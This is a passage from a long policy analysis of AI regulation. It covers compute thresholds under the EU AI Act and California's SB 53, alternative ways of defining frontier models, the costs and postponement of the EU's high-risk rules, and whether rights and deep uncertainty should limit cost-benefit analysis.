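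The formula also doesn't specify what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If a developer spent 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training and 2 × 10^25 on generating data, SB 53 would apply only if both counted. States with identical thresholds could answer differently, and companies could try to exploit the ambiguity. The ambiguity will get worse if models start learning continuously while people use them, because training would then have no clear end.

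### How many models are above each threshold?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) combines a count from April 2025 with a forecast for the end of 2028. The table's figure for the lowest threshold is a count by Epoch AI, reported in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* when the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025.

| Threshold | Models in 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% range) |
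|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 201, possibly 327 | No forecast |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 (45 to 148) |

The 2025 counts are certainly too low for late 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

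For their forecast, Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute available for AI grows about fourfold a year and that developers keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. Their database includes only notable models, so it probably misses some models, especially those far below the frontier. But their totals also include models that companies may never offer in Europe or the United States, and image and video models that the AI Act may not treat as general-purpose.

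Covering more models does not necessarily make a law expensive. The Future Society estimated that strict European rules would cost about €1 million per model, so 165 models would cost about €165 million in total, spread over several years. The number of officials could be a tighter limit. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit stayed that size and the forecast were right, each staff member would have four or five models to watch by the end of 2028.

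Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It made a review one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but by April it had not committed to a change.

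### Should the threshold rise or fall?

How a compute threshold should change over time depends on whether it is meant to cover only frontier models or every model with a particular dangerous ability. The compute used for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold for frontier models has to rise at about that rate. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year, so a threshold meant to cover every model with that ability has to fall. After one year, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to rise to about 4.5 × 10^25 in the first case and fall to about 1.7 × 10^24 in the second.

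Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. That would keep the regulator's work fairly steady, but models with dangerous abilities would fall outside the law once the frontier moved far enough ahead. Developers would also find it harder to plan, because a rival's enormous training run could suddenly exempt their models.

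By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that fears superintelligent AI would kill everyone, proposed a draft international agreement in 2025 that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The limit is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, so it has to be low enough to allow for better algorithms that would make smaller runs more dangerous.

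A law that required only tests and reports could also set its threshold at 10^24 FLOP, because it would then cover DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25, so it presumes that GPT-4 is among the most advanced models but doesn't presume the same of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that outscores GPT-4 with little more than a quarter of its training compute.

Lowering the threshold would not fix this for long. If an ability takes 10^25 FLOP today, it will take 10^24 in about fifteen months at the rate Epoch AI estimates. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time the law would reach more small developers. For testing and reporting duties, 10^24 makes most sense as a temporary way to catch efficient developers before one of them openly releases a dangerous model. The duties prevent much less harm after such a release.

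### What could replace compute?

In an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, Maldonado argues that the compute thresholds have no strong technical basis. The Biden administration introduced the 10^26 threshold in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. As more models cross the threshold, harmless ones will face audits and reporting duties, while distilled models with abilities similar to those of much larger ones will stay below it.

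Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the second problem with o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

The main argument for using compute to draw the line is practical. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that developers can estimate compute before training and that others can measure and verify it. A compute threshold also exempts small firms without any paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise governments to be ready to replace the measure as well as the cutoff value.

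The table compares compute with the main alternatives.

| Measure | Harmless models it would cover | Dangerous models it would miss | When a developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More each year, if the number is fixed | Efficient, distilled and specialised models | Before training |
| Training cost | Expensive models with ordinary abilities | Cheap copies of recent frontier models | Before training |
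| Company revenue | Most models of large companies | Models from well-funded laboratories with few sales | At the end of each year |
| Tested capability | Few, if the tests are good | Models that hide an ability or that nobody tests | After some training |
| Number of users | Popular but weak models | Models that a few criminals use | After release |
| The developer's AI spending | Minor models of leading companies | Models from small or foreign developers | Before each year's work |

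**Cost.** Legislators have often added a cost threshold to protect small firms. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, at first covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. To include more efficient models, it also covered any that developers could expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. Training costs fall so fast that a cost threshold soon misses models as capable as those it first covered.

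**Revenue and users.** Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but not to whether its models need one. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train the most capable model in the world and escape California's stricter duties because it had no revenue yet. The number of users is a better guide to harms that grow with a model's popularity, such as bad medical advice, but a poor guide to the danger of a biological attack, which needs only one user. The AI Act lets the Commission consider the number of users when designating a model, and presumes a large effect on the market at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

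**Capability.** Maldonado wants Congress to ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, with advice from companies, and to update it regularly. This definition would come closest to measuring the danger the law targets. But if every developer had to test its models to find out whether it was exempt, small firms would have to pay for tests too. Dangerous behaviour can also appear during training, before testing is finished. An agency can update a definition faster than Congress can, but opponents can challenge the agency's version in court on grounds that would not work against a statute.

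Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate a developer as a whole once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed some level. American law already regulates banks and insurers as whole companies, partly because their products change quickly. Under this approach, a developer's duties could cover small models such as o1-mini, as well as risks not tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or leaking a new algorithm. But spending can also be a poor guide. A carmaker might spend billions on driving software without building a general-purpose model, so the law would still need to define which research counts.

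The state laws already do some of this. Their revenue threshold counts a company together with its affiliates, so a company cannot get under it by splitting itself up. They also require large developers to assess the risks of using models internally. But the required safety plans apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP, so a company could follow its plan for a very large model and leave out a smaller one that was better at hacking.

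### Which measure gives the best value?

How much each error matters depends on what the law requires. Suppose that testing a model costs $1 million and that testing a dangerous one prevents $200 million of expected harm. Testing is worthwhile for any model with more than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, so the law should cover many models that will turn out to be harmless. Now suppose that delaying a model costs $500 million and prevents $2 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. The delay is worthwhile only if the model has more than a 25% chance of being dangerous. Training compute alone is unlikely to justify an estimate that high, but a failed safety test might.

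The next table applies the same testing benefit to a wide threshold that covers 165 models and a narrow one that covers 15. Five models are dangerous, and the narrow threshold misses one of them. The 165 is the median forecast above, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Wide threshold | Narrow threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 165 | 15 |
| Dangerous models covered | 5 | 4 |
| Harm prevented | $1 billion | $800 million |
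| Net benefit if testing costs $1 million per model | $835 million | $785 million |
| Net benefit if testing costs $3 million per model | $505 million | $755 million |

At a cost of $1 million per model, the wide threshold is slightly better, even though 97% of the models it covers are harmless. The two are equal at about $1.3 million, and the narrow one is clearly better at $3 million. The narrow threshold would also be better at $1 million if officials watching 165 models missed a dangerous one they would have noticed among 15.

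A developer's spending on general-purpose AI research is probably the best single measure for deciding which companies a law should cover. This assumes that new dangers appear first at the companies that spend the most, that much of the cost of complying is fixed for each company, and that regulators have few experts. The United States has only five to ten of these top spenders, so a law could require them to test all their most capable models, whatever the training compute, at little total cost. Any delay or ban should then depend on the test results. Compute would still help regulators spot newcomers, since a company planning a training run of 10^26 FLOP can report it before the model exists.

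The first assumption is the weakest. If a small laboratory found a much cheaper way to train a frontier model, neither a law based on spending nor California's law would cover the model. The EU could designate it, but only if someone had tested it and noticed what it could do.

California could fix part of the problem without abandoning its threshold. It could require a large developer's safety plan to also cover any other model of the developer's that matches its frontier models on dangerous tasks. This would bring in models like o1-mini and add no duties for small companies. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, though only the legislature can change them.

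## Do the EU's rules for high-risk uses pass the test?

The argument for regulating only frontier models counts most heavily against the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. These rules cover software that helps to hire, grade or lend, however small the model, and will apply to many ordinary firms from December 2027. No firm has had to comply yet, so estimates of the cost depend on assumptions and range from about €1 billion over five years to €31 billion. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate the harm the rules would prevent.

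### What makes a use high-risk?

A system can be high-risk under product safety law or because its use appears on a list. According to the European Commission, the product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product such as a medical device. It applies only if EU law already requires an outside body to check the product.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, which the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area count as high-risk. A program that decides which applicants a university admits is high-risk, but a chatbot that explains the admission requirements is not. The classification depends on what the system is for, so it does not change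 if a person makes the final decision.

A listed system is exempt if it does only minor work, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving something a person has finished, checking past decisions for odd patterns, or preparing material for an assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples from schools, including a program that averages a student's marks, one that corrects the wording of an exam, one that flags sudden changes in a teacher's grading, and one that translates documents sent with applications.

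The Act's article *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which contains these exemptions, always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, using personal data to judge them or predict what they will do. A specialist quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* warns that this matters enormously for recruitment and credit software. A firm that relies on an exemption must record its reasons and register the system.

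Most duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the system and sells it or starts using it under their own name. The provider must manage risks, check the training data for gaps and bias, keep technical records, explain the system to customers and make sure people can oversee it. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design, testing and complaints. Before launch, it must confirm that the system meets the requirements. For most listed uses, it can do this without an outside inspector. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

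An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies and some lenders and insurers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. A firm that builds a tool for itself has the duties of both provider and deployer.

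### A teacher's homework tool

In *Let Europeans use AI*, Simon Grimm imagines a maths teacher who spends a weekend in spring 2028 building a tool for his class. The students take a quiz at the end of each week, and the tool then gives each of them homework at the right level. Grimm built a version of it in 20 minutes.

Annex III includes systems that evaluate what students have learned, even if the results only "steer the learning process". If the tool is high-risk, the teacher needs a risk management system, rules for handling data and an entry in an EU database. At a public school, somebody also has to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights.

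Grimm is not a lawyer and says he has low confidence that the Act applies. The teacher puts the tool into service, which is enough to bring it within the law, even though he does not supply it commercially and so does not place it on the market. The exemptions for research and for testing before sale do not apply, nor does the one for personal use, since he uses the tool at work.

One of Grimm's readers also pointed out that the program itself may contain no AI, even if an AI model wrote it. The Act does not apply if the program only picks questions from a list according to fixed rules, but it does apply if a model writes new homework for each student.

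Under the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, the tool is probably not high-risk. The guidelines treat assessment as high-risk if it leads to a grade or qualification, but not if it only gives feedback to help a student improve. They exclude systems that adjust the difficulty of course material to a student's performance, but include a learning assistant whose reports a teacher uses when deciding final grades. The tool would therefore not be high-risk if Grimm's teacher used the quizzes only to set homework, but it might be if he looked at the results when marking the class at the end of the year.

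Another of Grimm's examples is a small water company that uses AI to monitor the pressure in its pipes and adjust the valves. Under the draft guidelines, such a system is high-risk only if the company's government has officially identified the company as critical, and a small company may well not qualify. Grimm's third example, an electrician who uses AI to assign employees to jobs, is harder to classify, because the Act covers task allocation based on personal traits and it is debatable whether a skill is a trait.

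The guidelines weaken Grimm's examples but not his complaint that people must do a lot of work to find out whether the law applies to them. They are still a draft, and courts could read the Act differently. The target for the final version is the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

The German AI Association (2026) relays a complaint from a small legal technology firm that the rules relevant to it run to about 1,000 pages, which would take 33 hours to read at two minutes a page. A teacher would need to read far less, but if he read all of it, a tool that saved him an hour a week would take most of a school year to make up the time.

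Grimm expects that, in practice, most people in the teacher's position will never have heard of the Act and that the authorities will not pursue them. The rules would then cost these people nothing, but would also prevent none of the harm they might do. The firms that pay to comply would be those careful or large enough to worry about a fine, and their systems are not necessarily the most harmful.

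### Should the EU keep only its frontier rules?

Grimm wants to keep the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models and to ease or remove most rules for high-risk uses. He thinks nobody can list in advance all the uses of a technology as general as electricity. He argues that European countries should experiment, watch what happens and then act nationally where the harm exceeds the benefit. He fears that otherwise frustration with the whole Act will grow until its best parts are cut along with its worst.

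He thinks people who worry about catastrophic risks keep quiet about the cost of the high-risk rules because they fear that reopening the Act would endanger the frontier rules. He advises them to speak up, which he thinks would gain them credibility with everyone else.

In a long reply, one reader disputes nearly every step of Grimm's argument. The reader objects to waiting for harm before acting, and argues that a widely used homework tool could change how children learn. The reader considers each duty reasonable in itself and doubts that Grimm has shown how burdensome the duties are. The reader also says the EU is already revising the law, as a government should when it cannot foresee everything, and that Grimm discusses biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not the harms AI already causes.

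The last objection is the strongest, because false debt claims and biased screening have already hurt many people, and existing law often took years to respond. Grimm's plan to experiment first would work well for the homework tool. If it sets the wrong exercises, the teacher will notice within a week or two and can stop using it. But a rejected job applicant sees only her own result, so a country could experiment with hiring software for years without learning that the software was biased.

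The number of people affected also matters. Suppose a company spends €330,000 on compliance for a program that screens 100,000 university applicants. That is €3.30 per applicant, which seems a modest price for checking a decision that can shape a career. The same sum would be €11,000 per student if the program were used only for one teacher's 30 students. The Act's list doesn't distinguish between these cases, although the Commission considered the number of people affected when it drew up the list.

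### Where the €31 billion came from

The best-known estimate of the Act's cost comes from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published by the Center for Data Innovation. Mueller predicted that the draft law would reduce investment in AI by almost 20% and cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025. He calculated that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could face compliance costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

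Mueller took his figures from a study that CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, carried out for the Commission. They estimated that complying would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system, or about €29,000 for one that costs €170,000 to develop. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all spending on AI. CEPS and the consultancies had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and the Commission had put the share at 5% to 15%.

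The 17% estimate also assumes that a firm does none of the required work yet, although most developers already test their products for accuracy, for example. Mueller counted the cost of everything the Act requires, while CEPS wanted to count only the cost of work that firms wouldn't otherwise do.

The €400,000 figure for a small firm has a similar origin. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller seems to have added the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance. CEPS replied that a firm pays the full amount only if it has no such system, and that it pays less for later products.

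CEPS is right about that, but by its own figures, a firm that does start from nothing would pay between €550,000 and €687,000 over five years to set up and maintain a quality management system. A firm with ten high-risk products would pay at most €69,000 for each, while a firm with only one would pay the whole sum for it. The burden is heaviest for a start-up with a single product, which is also the kind of firm least likely to have such a system already.

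The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment gave a much lower figure, a maximum of around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases, according to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* explains that the Commission's assessment left out some of the study's cost categories, an omission that the Center for Data Innovation apparently missed. Comparing €10,000 with €400,000 therefore means comparing a firm that already has most of the procedures with one that has none.

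### How many systems are high-risk?

Mueller also calculated that more than a third of the economy, excluding finance, would count as high-risk. He reached this figure by adding up whole sectors such as education and health. CEPS pointed out that the Act covers particular uses within a sector, so timetable software does not become high-risk just because a school uses it.

Later estimates of the share were higher than the Commission's. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, examined 106 AI systems that companies use. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%, so the true share in its sample could be from 18% to 58%. In an earlier appliedAI survey of more than 100 European AI start-ups, about a third expected their products to be high-risk.

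Neither sample represents all AI in Europe, and both studies came before negotiators agreed the final exemptions for minor tasks. Start-ups may also have overestimated the law's reach because they were worried about it. But it still matters that specialists could not classify two systems in five. The draft guidelines should reduce that share, and the answers for education suggest many of the doubtful cases will turn out not to be high-risk.

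The table starts from Mueller's €31 billion and changes the assumptions. It uses the share of systems as the share of spending, though the two may differ.

| Assumption | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 17% extra on all AI spending | €31 billion |
| 17% extra on 58% of spending | €18 billion |
| 17% extra on 35% of spending | €10.9 billion |
| 17% extra on 18% of spending | €5.6 billion |
| 17% extra on 10% of spending | €3.1 billion |
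| 17% extra on 5% of spending | €1.6 billion |
| 10% of spending, and firms pay €10,000 per system instead of €29,000 | €1.1 billion |

The cost estimate depends most on the share of systems that are high-risk. Counting a tenth of AI spending instead of all of it lowers the estimate by €27.9 billion. Assuming that firms already do much of the work then lowers it by another €2 billion, about two thirds of the remainder.

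All these figures leave out forgone benefits. Mueller acknowledged that his total did not count losses from slower productivity growth or from start-ups moving abroad. The total also relies on a 2020 forecast of AI spending, made before the boom in generative AI, so it would probably be larger today.

### What would the rules prevent?

The Commission's 2021 assessment estimated compliance costs in euros but mostly described the benefits in words, such as safer products, fewer violations of fundamental rights and more trust in AI. The Commission conceded that good evidence on harm from AI was scarce because nobody collected it systematically. The British government had the same problem. *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which it commissioned from Frontier Economics, modelled how several kinds of regulation would affect the AI market but could not quantify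 the benefit of preventing harm.

Break-even analysis can still show how much harm the rules would have to prevent. The Dutch government has promised at least €900 million to victims of the childcare benefits affair. If the high-risk rules cost €3.1 billion over five years, or €620 million a year, they would have to prevent one such affair somewhere in the EU about every year and a half. If they cost €1.1 billion over the same period, they would have to prevent one about every four years, and if they cost €31 billion, nearly seven a year.

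Seven such scandals a year is not believable, but one every four years might be, in a union of about 450 million people. The comparison is rough, since compensation is an imperfect measure of harm and a test for bias would not have stopped the ruinous repayment demands. But the rules could also prevent many smaller harms that never become a scandal. Some people would refuse to weigh a violation of someone's rights against a firm's expenses, whatever the totals.

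The legal scholar Martin Ebers criticises the Act for having no analysis of this kind. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and regulates high-risk uses regardless of their benefits. He contrasts it with the EU's law on medical devices, which lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefit is greater. Suppose an opaque program detects more tumours than one whose reasoning doctors can follow. The medical devices law allows a regulator to weigh the extra detections against the opacity, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act does.

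The omission is partial, because the Commission must consider how likely and how large the benefits are before it adds a use to Annex III. But Ebers notes that this is only one of many factors, and that nobody has published an account of how the original uses got onto the list. He attributes the original choices largely to political compromise. A reader told Grimm, more bluntly, that the list looked like a record of which professions had lobbied successfully to keep AI out.

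But Ebers does not share Grimm's conclusion. He is just as critical of the rules for the most capable models, because nobody can quantify a "systemic" risk as a risk-based law requires. He also thinks the EU can repair most of the Act without repealing it. The Commission can issue guidelines and, under certain conditions, remove uses from Annex III. He wants it to base those decisions on evidence about both harm and benefit.

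### Does the Act help firms that want to use AI?

Defenders of the Act point out that most AI faces few new duties. The Commission estimates that at least 85% of AI systems are not high-risk. A spam filter or a program that forecasts a shop's sales needs no assessment, and the provider of an ordinary customer service chatbot mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

Some also expect the rules to increase the use of AI by making buyers trust it. In a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) cites Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who describe the Act as guardrails that could give firms enough legal certainty to innovate more confidently. Niestadt also cites researchers who fear the opposite.

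A sound economic argument supports the claim about trust. Suppose 100 hospitals want to buy a program and each would spend €5,000 checking it. If they could all rely on one official assessment that costs €300,000, they would save €200,000 between them. With only 20 hospitals, the assessment would cost €200,000 more than the checks it replaced. A common standard is therefore most useful for products with many customers who cannot easily judge quality themselves.

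There is little evidence that this happens with AI. Frontier Economics found that greater consumer trust could offset a significant part of the cost of regulation, but called the finding indicative because so little information exists. In addition, most providers of listed systems will assess themselves, and a hospital may not put much trust in a supplier's own declaration.

### The 2026 postponement

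The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before the high-risk rules had taken effect, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the rules for Annex III uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliamentary Research Service expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, according to its *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

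The main reason was that the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards. A standard turns a vague duty, such as making a system "accurate", into a test an engineer can carry out, and a firm that meets an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Many governments were also late in choosing authorities to enforce the rules.

Compliance costs more without standards. The European Commission surveyed companies that had joined a voluntary scheme to prepare for the Act, and 20% of those that responded expected their costs to be at least 80% higher without standards. Another 27% expected an increase of 20% to 50%. The Commission admitted that it had no reliable calculations of the Act's costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

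The Omnibus makes some permanent changes too. Any small or medium-sized firm can now use a simpler quality management system, which the Act originally allowed only for firms with fewer than ten employees. Somewhat larger firms, with up to 750 employees, can use simplified documentation. The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software meant only to improve efficiency or convenience does not normally count. It did not change the list of uses in Annex III.

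ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology firms, welcomed these changes but noted that a later deadline does not make compliance cheaper. It still estimates that compliance for one high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros, which matches the 2021 estimate for a firm with no quality management system. The simpler version should lower that cost, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

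The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from a package that changes the AI Act along with the rules on data, cookies and the reporting of cyberattacks. The German AI Association cites the €5 billion as a sign of how much the AI Act burdens firms, even though the figure covers the whole package.

For the changes to the AI Act alone, Niestadt reports an estimate of up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs:

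- €222.75 million from no longer requiring firms to make sure that their staff understand AI
- €68 million to €204 million from postponing the high-risk rules
- €2.5 million from extending relief to somewhat larger firms.

More than half of the maximum saving therefore comes from a training duty that applies to every firm that provides or uses AI, whatever the risk. In the end, lawmakers only softened that duty. Firms must still take steps to train their staff but no longer have to guarantee a result, so the saving will be smaller than the Commission estimated for its original proposal.

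Like the rules for general-purpose models, the training duty entered the Act during negotiations, so the 2021 impact assessment did not examine its costs.

Whether the postponement shows that the original law failed the test depends on how much harm the rules prevent. Suppose the high-risk rules cost €700 million a year with standards and 80% more, or €1.26 billion, without them. If the rules prevent €1 billion of harm a year, they are worth having only with standards, so the EU was right both to pass the law and to delay it. If they prevent €2 billion, the delay is a mistake, because they would be worth their cost even without standards. If they prevent only €500 million, the EU should abandon them.

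The EU has not published the figures needed to tell these cases apart. The Commission did no impact assessment of the Omnibus, saying the changes were technical, though some of the people it consulted disagreed. The Commission estimated how much firms would save from the delay but not how much harm would occur during it. The settlements in Australia's Robodebt affair came to about US$380 million, so preventing one failure of that size could outweigh a year's savings from the postponement.

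The delay may also extend beyond the official dates. A system already on the market in December 2027 does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company whose hiring program might not meet the requirements therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterward.

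### What happened with similar laws

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and gives some idea of how much a broad digital law can burden businesses. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones and found that the Europeans stored 26% less data two years after the law took effect.

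These studies show that a law can prevent products from existing as well as make them more expensive. But many of the lost apps had few users, and the law was partly meant to reduce how much personal data is stored. The studies did not measure how much privacy people gained. The high-risk rules also apply to far fewer organisations than the GDPR, which covers almost every organisation that holds personal data.

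Grimm considers it plausible that complying with the AI Act would cost firms about as much as complying with the GDPR, and cites GDPR costs of $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and up to $70 million for large ones. The $1.7 million figure cannot be typical. The Commission estimates that about 11 million organisations are subject to the GDPR, and if each had paid that much, the total would have been almost $19 trillion, roughly the EU's annual output. The figure may be accurate for some firms that handle a lot of data, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary firm would pay under the AI Act.

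Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It would have required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to assess the effects of their systems. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then repealed it and replaced it with a narrower law before those duties took effect.

The repeal shows that such laws are hard to sustain politically, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem that their costs exceed their benefits. Firms know they would have to pay for assessments and can lobby against them, while the people whom an assessment would save from a biased decision don't know who they are. Because the duties never applied, Colorado also produced no data on what they would have cost or what harm they would have prevented.

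California offers better evidence on cost. Its privacy agency wrote rules for businesses that use automated systems to make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. The rules let people find out how a business uses such a system and often opt out. The agency first estimated that the rules would cost businesses $834 million in the first year. In 2025, after complaints, it narrowed them to systems that replace or nearly replace human judgement. It then lowered its estimate to $143 million and expected that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

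These are forecasts by the agency that wrote the rules, and they don't include a dollar value for fairer decisions. But they confirm that the cost of such a law depends mostly on how many systems it covers. The EU could save a lot in the same way by excluding systems that only advise a human, which it currently covers. But it would lose some of the benefit. The Dutch tax authority's model only chose which files officials would examine by hand, so a test like California's would probably have excluded it.

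## Should rights and unknown probabilities limit the test?

California's privacy agency put no dollar value on fairer decisions. Some people think nobody should, because the right not to suffer discrimination has no dollar value and a rule protecting it therefore cannot fail a cost-benefit test. Other critics accept dollar values but doubt that anyone knows the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to calculate the expected harm. Others think that when to regulate matters more than whether a rule would be worth its cost today.

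### Can a large saving justify discrimination?

Suppose a hiring program saves employers €5 million a year, which they pass on to a million customers at €5 each. The program also rejects 100 qualified people because of their ethnicity, and each of them loses €20,000 in wages. A ban would cost €5 million and prevent a loss of €2 million, so it would fail a standard cost-benefit test. A strict analyst would count even less than €2 million, because other applicants get the jobs and the wages. Someone who believes in rights would object that no number of €5 discounts can make up for rejecting a person because of her ethnicity.

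Economists can partly answer this objection with distributional weights, which make a euro count for more when it goes to a poorer person. If the rejected applicants earn a third as much as the customers and their losses get three times the weight, the loss becomes €6 million and the ban passes the test. But the weights adjust only for income. If the applicants earned as much as the customers, their loss would count as €2 million again, though the discrimination would be just as wrong. And if the program saved two million customers €5 each, the ban would fail even with the loss weighted at €6 million.

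### How EU law handles rights

EU law almost never allows an employer to reject people because of their ethnicity. If a program uses a neutral criterion that happens to disadvantage one ethnic group, the employer has to show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A court would ask whether a fairer program could have done the same job, rather than add up the customers' savings.

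Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, finds similar reasoning in the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A provider must reduce the risks, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. Teichmann interprets this using the safety engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, the provider keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth.

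The engineering principle is stricter than a cost-benefit test. Suppose a safeguard costs €150,000 and prevents €100,000 of harm. A cost-benefit analyst would leave it out, but under the engineering principle the provider would probably have to pay for it, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit. If the safeguard cost €10 million, the provider could refuse. Teichmann does not say at what multiple the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

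The AI Act also sets no number for how much bias is acceptable. In Teichmann's reading, any remaining bias that leads to systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable, because it conflicts with the right to equal treatment. The standard tightens over time, because a provider can no longer defend a bias as unavoidable once developers have better methods for removing it.

Ebers criticised the Act for having no general comparison of risks and benefits, but a legislator who wanted to protect rights might leave it out on purpose. Even the EU's firmest limits involve some weighing. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and stopping terrorist attacks.

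### Protecting rights on a limited budget

Some people have what economists call protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything else. Kaivanto (2025) points out in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that such values do not fit into a cost-benefit analysis. Taken literally, they imply that a one-in-a-billion chance of violating a right outweighs any benefit. No country runs its courts that way. Governments accept some wrongful convictions rather than spend far more on each trial to make them rarer.

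Protecting rights also takes money and staff. Suppose an equality regulator can afford 20 audits a year, and one in 1,000 applicants suffers discrimination whichever program screens them. Auditing 20 programs that each screen 100,000 people can help 2,000 victims, while auditing 20 that each screen 100 people can help only two. A regulator who refuses to put a price on a right still has good reason to count how many violations each audit prevents. Teichmann likewise notes that leaving low-risk AI alone saves resources for enforcement elsewhere.

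A reasonable compromise is to let rights set limits and use cost-benefit analysis within them. A legislature can decide that no saving justifies ethnic discrimination in hiring, and analysts can then look for the cheapest effective way to prevent it. Many people seem to think about fairness this way. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) cites experiments in which people chose a principle for distributing goods, and most wanted the highest average as long as nobody fell below a minimum.

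The rights objection weakens the case for regulating only frontier models. Most of the documented violations, such as those in the Dutch benefits affair, came from ordinary software, and they are wrong even if safety spending brings a better return at the frontier. The objection does not weaken the case for having frontier rules at all, since a catastrophe would violate rights too.

### When the largest losses decide the answer

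In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the economist Martin Weitzman studied what happens to cost-benefit analysis when nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are. He compared two probability curves for how much the world would warm if greenhouse gases doubled. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, but one gives a 1.4% chance of at least 10°C, while the other gives less than one in a million.

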